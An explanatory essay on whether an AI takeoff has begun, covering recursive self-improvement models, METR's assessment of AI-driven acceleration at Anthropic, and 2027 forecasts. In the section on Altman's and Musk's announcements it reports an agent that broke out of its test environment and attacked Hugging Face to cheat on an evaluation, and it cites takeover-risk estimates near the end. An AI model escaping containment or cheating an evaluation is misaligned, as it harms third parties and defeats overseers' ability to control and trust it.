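# Why observers will disagree about whether an AI takeoff has begun

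## What an AI takeoff is and how it would sustain itself

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which in turn speed it up further. Informed people disagree in late 2026 about whether one has started. Some leaders of AI companies say it has, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who announced in July that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity is the moment when machines begin to surpass human intelligence by improving themselves. Other experts accept that AI is speeding up AI research but deny that the process sustains itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to keep itself going, and concluded that it was still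 too weak, though apparently getting stronger. People can disagree even when they apply the same test. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on what would count as a singularity but disagreed about whether it had come.

Few people on either side doubt that AI systems now help build AI systems. They disagree about how much AI helps, a question that can be stated fairly precisely with some simple algebra.

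### Good's argument and the words for it

The statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who helped popularize the term "singularity", quoted these passages in *The Coming Technological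 Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Good got the date wrong, but the bigger problem is the word "unquestionably". His argument establishes that each machine could design a better successor, but not how long each redesign would take or how much better the successor would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the redesigns may take longer and longer, and the sequence can continue indefinitely without anything like an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection and add that a shortage of another input, such as chips or data, could also stop the sequence.

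Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers apply the term to any such feedback and others only to feedback strong enough to need no human help. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress many years of AI progress into a short time. A software-only singularity is an intelligence explosion that happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It gets so much attention partly because chip factories take years to build, while a company can run a better algorithm on the machines it already owns. Another reason, given by Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware and would miss a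 software-only singularity.

### The feedback loop

A company that wants to improve its AI models has two main inputs. One is research labour, which includes thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. The other is computing power for experiments, which are needed because researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work. Experiments use a great deal of computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

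With these inputs researchers find better algorithms. Algorithms here include the design of the network, the training method, the choice of data and the "scaffolding", meaning the ordinary software that lets a model use tools or split up a task. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A team that can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power has in effect tripled its chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years. Developers have also been buying far more chips, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that the two sources together have recently increased effective compute for training about tenfold a year.

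More effective compute yields more capable models, and this becomes a feedback loop when those models take over part of the research that produced them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at one company. Until 2023 people wrote code and documents themselves. Then chatbots supplied short snippets for people to paste in, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files.

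A better algorithm adds research labour by letting the same chips run more copies of a model, and it can also make each copy more able. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. It is much harder to estimate how many extra researchers' labour a more able copy adds, and most formal models of the loop include only the number of copies.

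### When the loop runs away

The simplest of these models comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe growth driven by research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let S be the level of software, L the amount of research labour, and g the proportional rate at which S grows:

g = c·L^λ·S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one moment, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. If L stays constant, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

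While people do the research, L grows as companies hire. Progress holds steady when the new hires just offset the growing difficulty, which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as labour. Economists call this ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research. Software doubles r times each time research input doubles, so researchers can estimate r from historical data before AI systems do any research.

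If AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, and software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r exceeds 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, and in the model S becomes infinite after a time of 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. Software would run into physical limits well before then. Forethought estimates that there is room for 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent pace before it reaches those limits.

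Eth and Davidson give a numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each further doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the infinite series finishes in 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. Since the workforce doubles each time, this happens when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of 2 per doubling.

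Nobody knows r precisely. Epoch AI estimated it at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. Epoch AI's median estimates for computer vision and three other fields were above 1, with very wide ranges. These 2024 figures describe human research on older kinds of software, mostly done while chips were becoming more plentiful every year. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

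### Why experiment compute matters

That last cut matters a lot because the equation above treats labour as the only input to research. Suppose research input instead combines labour L and experiment compute K as L^(1−ε)·K^ε. If K stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, research input grows only in proportion to L^(1−ε). The effective λ falls to (1−ε)·λ, and the condition for a runaway becomes (1−ε)·r > 1.

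Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, set ε at about two thirds, roughly the share of research spending that AI companies put into compute. Under that assumption, doubling AI labour raises research input by only 26%, so r would have to exceed 3 for the takeoff to sustain itself. They conclude that this correction pushes all their estimates below 1.

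The strongest reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments, and the penalty drops out of the formula. Whether this is enough to sustain a runaway depends on which experiments are informative. Eth and Davidson grant that if the best models are many generations past GPT-3, training a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop may teach researchers very little. They also think that AI researchers could design sharper experiments or turn to methods that need fewer large ones. Both points are plausible, but there is little data on either.

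If labour and compute complement each other strongly enough, adding labour can speed up progress only up to a fixed limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives one such formula, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's software progress at most about 30-fold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one input substitutes for the other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

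Training time is a lesser obstacle. A large training run can take months, but a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before it. Any number of runs then fits into 20 months, so retraining delays an explosion but does not prevent it.

### A one-off speed-up and a self-sustaining one

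In the cases so far AI did either none of the research or all of it. The situation in 2026 lies in between, and there the same algebra allows a third outcome, in which AI makes progress faster by a fixed factor and then no faster. Suppose that AI multiplies the work of human researchers, so that each doubling of software raises research input by some fraction θ of a doubling. Staff and chips meanwhile keep growing at a combined rate n because companies keep spending. Progress then settles at

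g = r·n/(1−f), where f = θ·r

and f is the strength of the feedback. Without help from AI the same company would progress at r·n. If f is one half, progress ends up twice as fast as that, and if f is 0.8, five times as fast. It accelerates for a while, levels off at the new pace, and stays there for as long as spending keeps growing. The ratio of the new pace to the old one is the acceleration factor. Only when f reaches 1 does the levelling-off disappear.

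One could tell the two apart by freezing the staff, the chips and the budget. With f below 1, progress would then slow down. With f above 1, it would keep speeding up from AI's own contribution, which is what "self-sustaining acceleration" means. No company is going to run that test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to three-fold, so AI's contribution is always mixed with the effect of heavy spending. Some of that money comes from better AI, since revenue pays for chips. This creates a second feedback loop, slower than the software one, which could push the total above 1 even if software alone stays below it.

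They estimate that the software loop falls below this threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and find that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they use a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude, the company's AI model. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the speedup comes to about 9% a point. Dividing 9% by 15% gives an f of roughly 0.6. By the formula above, the pace of progress would eventually rise to a little more than double and stay there.

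The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still take just as long. But 9% is an average over a period in which the models became much more useful, so the latest points may well be worth more than the first ones.

A speed-up that will level off looks much the same at the start as one that will not, because moving from the old pace to the new one is itself an acceleration. As AI takes over more of the work, research labour surges whatever the value of r, and r governs only what happens afterwards. Eth and Davidson's figures show how long the ambiguity could last. Suppose that AI has just automated all of the research and that software first doubles in a month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is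 slowing, yet software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which they put in the same range as 2025's progress from better software and more hardware combined. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Someone with a reliable gauge of software could separate the two cases by the second doubling, but no such gauge exists. Progress can also be very fast before it levels off. If software first doubled in three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one.

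The strength of the feedback can also change over time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot speeds up the harvest at first, but much less once the low branches are bare. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even unlimited progress on that step can at most double overall efficiency. In such a case, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for a time and then fail, so an observer's correct report of a runaway could be out of date within months.

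## METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders with enough data can check whether a company's progress has sped up, though no company will hold its chips and staff constant to find out whether that progress sustains itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Much of the later argument about a takeoff is about this result. METR measured a trend in benchmark scores, inferred broader capability from those scores, and guessed at the causes, with weaker evidence at each step.

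### Eleven weeks of access

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reported that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data and interview its staff. METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

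In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes metrics on pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. It also includes training compute, benchmark scores for models Anthropic never released, and the company's forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys to the list.

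The scores for unreleased models mattered most for the public part of the result. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact the text, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

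METR disclosed that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### What AECI measures

The public evidence rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both use a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's expected score is

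score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting program then looks for the values of C, D and a that best match all the scores on record. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and on any one benchmark each extra point of C multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Because the program fits everything at once, it can compare two models that never took the same test. Anthropic adds many private benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores do not line up with those Epoch AI publishes.

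A point on such an index has no obvious meaning in hours or dollars, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a rough translation into time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Under this translation, a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so if the index climbs twice as fast, the time horizon doubles in half the time.

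### The benchmark trend

METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By dprkay's figures, the later trend is about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. As Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption probably matters so much because the formula's curve is almost flat once a model scores 98% on a benchmark, so a far better model would score hardly any higher. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in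 this way. The measured distance between the newest models then depends on a few very hard tests and on what the analyst assumes about difficulty.

The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier period may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be the misleading ones. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

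METR measured acceleration against a historical baseline, and it lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. METR's baseline covers 19 months, but some accounts of the study are imprecise about this. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, describes the comparison in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as one with the previous twelve months, and the Associated Press wrote of "a year ago". A twelve-month baseline would probably have given more weight to the slow stretch.

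Judging by public models alone, progress may have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family larger than its previous top models, called Opus, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's graph with the help of an AI model and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the figure is 1.69. These are one person's refits of a few points with large error bars, so they are weak evidence for any particular number. They do suggest that people who simply repeat the 1.9 figure are too confident, because progress speeds up in every version of the fit but in some versions falls well short of doubling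 its pace.

### From scores to capability

METR's headline figure is a judgement based on the 1.9 and much other evidence. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The evidence includes redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR warns that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

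There are still reasons to take the judgement seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was probably not reading its hopes or fears into the data. Anthropic's central estimate, in the private version of its August risk report, was also just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, rated the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

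"Well-specified" tasks are ones that someone can state clearly and grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. Much of research is deciding what to try next, and METR is uncertain how far gains on graded tasks carry over to such work. AI developers also train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, and dprkay adds that people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, which may make the index form straight lines however the underlying capabilities are changing. METR's own tests of public models do not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

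*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates derived from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect METR's result, which is a ratio of growth rates, but a growing gap could. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. None of these figures come from Anthropic, so they cast doubt on METR's inference but don't refute it.

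### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is probably its firmest conclusion about causes, since it saw the compute data. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this a substantially uncertain guess.

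METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, so AI's effect also depends on how much the pace has increased. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. If the pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's multiplier is about 1.2, and if it is 3 times, the multiplier is about 2.1. So even someone who accepts the 80% should be unsure whether AI is adding a fifth to the speed of progress or doubling it.

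The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. Brinsa relays one researcher's account that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that people now test many more with AI help. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one researcher's favoured explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

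In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

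The best rival explanation I have seen in print for the acceleration in late 2025 is a change in training methods. In 2024 AI developers began to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by these models, in three of four measures of capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread still in use, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR by comparing individual companies. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company's progress doubled in speed once, and progress in the industry's best models has not doubled in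 speed twice, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should not be the same change arriving later.

METR's view is compatible with this, since METR also thinks that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what sustains the faster pace now. According to Cotra, METR's position is that AI is probably the large majority of the reason capabilities are *still* improving faster, whatever started it, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The fact that the faster pace has lasted is weak evidence by itself. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace also held steady after 2024, and no one credited coding agents for it. METR saw internal measures that might distinguish the two explanations, but readers who have not seen them can rely on little except their trust in METR.

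### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

METR did not measure f, the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research, which decides whether there is a runaway. If AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.7 and the effect has already levelled off, the formula for a one-off speed-up gives an f of about 0.4, far below the runaway threshold of 1. If the pace is still rising, f could be much higher, even above 1. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would mean the pace is still rising, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

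METR reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The feedback METR observed therefore still depends on people, so it provides little direct evidence about what would happen without them.

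In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 estimates of the returns to AI research, tries to work out what the study implies for each link in the loop. The link from better models to more research labour now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labour. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger. Labour grew faster while compute did not, yet progress still roughly doubled, which should not happen under strict bottleneck models. But compute could become a bottleneck a little later, and some algorithms may work only at scales that a fixed stock of chips cannot reach.

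The remaining link is from research effort back to better models. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier to make, as with reinforcement learning, and takes this as slight evidence that the returns to research are higher than they seemed. Someone who doubts that AI contributed much to the speed-up should give this explanation more weight, since something else must account for the faster progress. Davidson came away much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, and thinks the latter "could go either way".

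## The view that takeoff has begun

Davidson left open whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Others say a takeoff is already under way, and some said so long before METR published anything.

### Altman's and Musk's announcements

In June 2025 Sam Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that the takeoff had started. He argued that the change would come gradually, with each new ability soon becoming routine (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In July 2026 he told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The interview came out days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply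 to a post about that incident and other advances. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Musk had been making this claim since January and repeated it in August, when he added that AI was already superhuman at many things.

Neither man named a rate, a threshold or a measurement. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change is as gradual as Altman describes, people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is therefore hard to see what would count against the claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports an objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, who said that the agent was only pursuing a task people had set it and that OpenAI could still shut it down, whereas in a singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. But an AI system does not need goals of its own to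 speed up AI research. Axios made the more relevant point that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic

The argument that takeoff has begun dates from November 2026 and starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra published the fullest version the day after METR's study came out. She thinks people underrate the result, because AI can double a company's overall rate of progress only if it makes the company's researchers far more than twice as fast.

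She first separates algorithms from chips. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and AI's help to researchers raises only the second. Suppose chips and algorithms each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while chips still supply one, algorithms must supply three, a threefold speed-up. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the old progress, their speed-up would be 2.5-fold. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

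Cotra assumes that research labour (L) and experiment compute (K) matter equally, so that research output is proportional to L^½·K^½. If K stays the same, quadrupling labour only doubles output. To speed up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times, AI therefore has to speed up labour 4 to 9 times. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

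Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes progress faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Growth in hiring and chip purchases used to offset this, but it was only enough for the old pace of progress. Anthropic's human staff is growing at roughly the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress the uplift must be about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

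She asks readers to imagine that everyone at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, and does all their thinking, reading and typing in that time. She means a greater speedup than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people never get ten times as much done per hour as one. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

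Such a large figure is hard to reconcile with how limited the models still are. Linch grants that they can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business on their own. His explanation is that AI research must be more like mathematics, which has well-defined problems, than like running a business. This is plausible, but he infers it from METR's result, so it cannot also be evidence for that result.

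### How well the estimate holds up

Cotra mainly checks her estimate of a 10-fold uplift against the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, and she finds that the two line up surprisingly well. METR did not put much weight on the polls. Cotra can answer that she derived her figure from the pace of progress, not from the polls, so two weak but independent estimates agree. But her range is so wide that a reported uplift of 5 or 15 would have fitted about as well.

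Cotra's figure also depends heavily on METR's. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.2. Cotra's first two steps turn that into an algorithmic speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4 and a labour uplift of about 2. At the high end, the pace is three times the old one, AI's factor is about 2.1 and the labour uplift is between 7 and 11. So someone who thinks METR's central estimate is too high has no reason to believe in a tenfold uplift either.

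If the staff are right that their uplift is 12, that is enough to roughly double overall progress under any of three published weightings of labour and compute. Cotra weights the two equally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which would change Cotra's range of 4 to 9 into roughly 3.5 to 7. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which would change the range to 8 to 27. An uplift of 12 would make algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights, 3.5 times under Cotra's and 2.3 times under Ho and Whitfill's.

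Tadepalli mainly objects to a different premise, that experiment compute grew only at its old rate. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. If labour and compute both rose by the same factor, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5 times would take only 2.5 times as much of each, whereas Cotra's assumptions would require about 6 times as much labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%.

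METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that researchers use to test ideas. Davidson, by contrast, says that only labour growth has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right, a defender of Cotra could still argue that Anthropic bought or reassigned those chips because AI had made them worth more, so AI caused the acceleration indirectly. I think that is a fair reply if the question is whether AI caused the faster progress, but it does not support the case for a software-only singularity, which has to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

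### Forecasts for 2027

Cotra then considers what follows if researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year. Better models should cut that time further, and the faster research should produce the next models sooner. She says that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) within a year.

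Linch similarly reasons that a twofold speed-up this year may soon become fourfold and then eightfold. He is the most explicit that the process has begun, placing the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement, which he defines as an autonomous runaway. That definition fits poorly with METR's finding that the most important parts of model training still depend on people.

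The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human researchers, and even if it could instead replace those researchers with the best in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that the second arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

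They used several methods to date the first milestone:

| What they extrapolate | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Models' "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), at the recent rate with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra index point speeds up research | December 2027, or July 2027 without the staff reports |
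| Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods rely on evidence about one company, and several rely on METR's estimate. The full model is also sensitive to its starting point. Its predicted date moves later if the forecasters require the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, because AI's contribution must then have grown more slowly than in most of the model's runs. Other errors could make the dates too late. Several of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that an exponential extrapolation of the staff reports is too conservative, although the reports themselves may be too optimistic.

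The automation row uses data from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such extrapolation could mislead because AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

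The AI Futures Project changed its mind quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, they judged that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, five months earlier than in their scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's study was the biggest reason for the change. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not firmly conclude why their model had been wrong.

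Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who had expected the milestones soonest, explained his reasoning in a discussion with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate, and more likely than not by a lot. He expects the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, to disappear fairly quickly as it does. His answer to people who cite those weaknesses as reasons for doubt is that an AI system has to be good at AI research before it is good at everything else, and the research then fixes the rest. He puts the chance of such an explosion within about three years above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%.

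Paul Christiano, who led work on AI alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave his view as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, so he thinks the year will more likely pass without it. He puts the risk that AI systems take over from humanity in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies move at full speed without precautions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and his argument depends as much on how severe the harm could be as on how likely it is.

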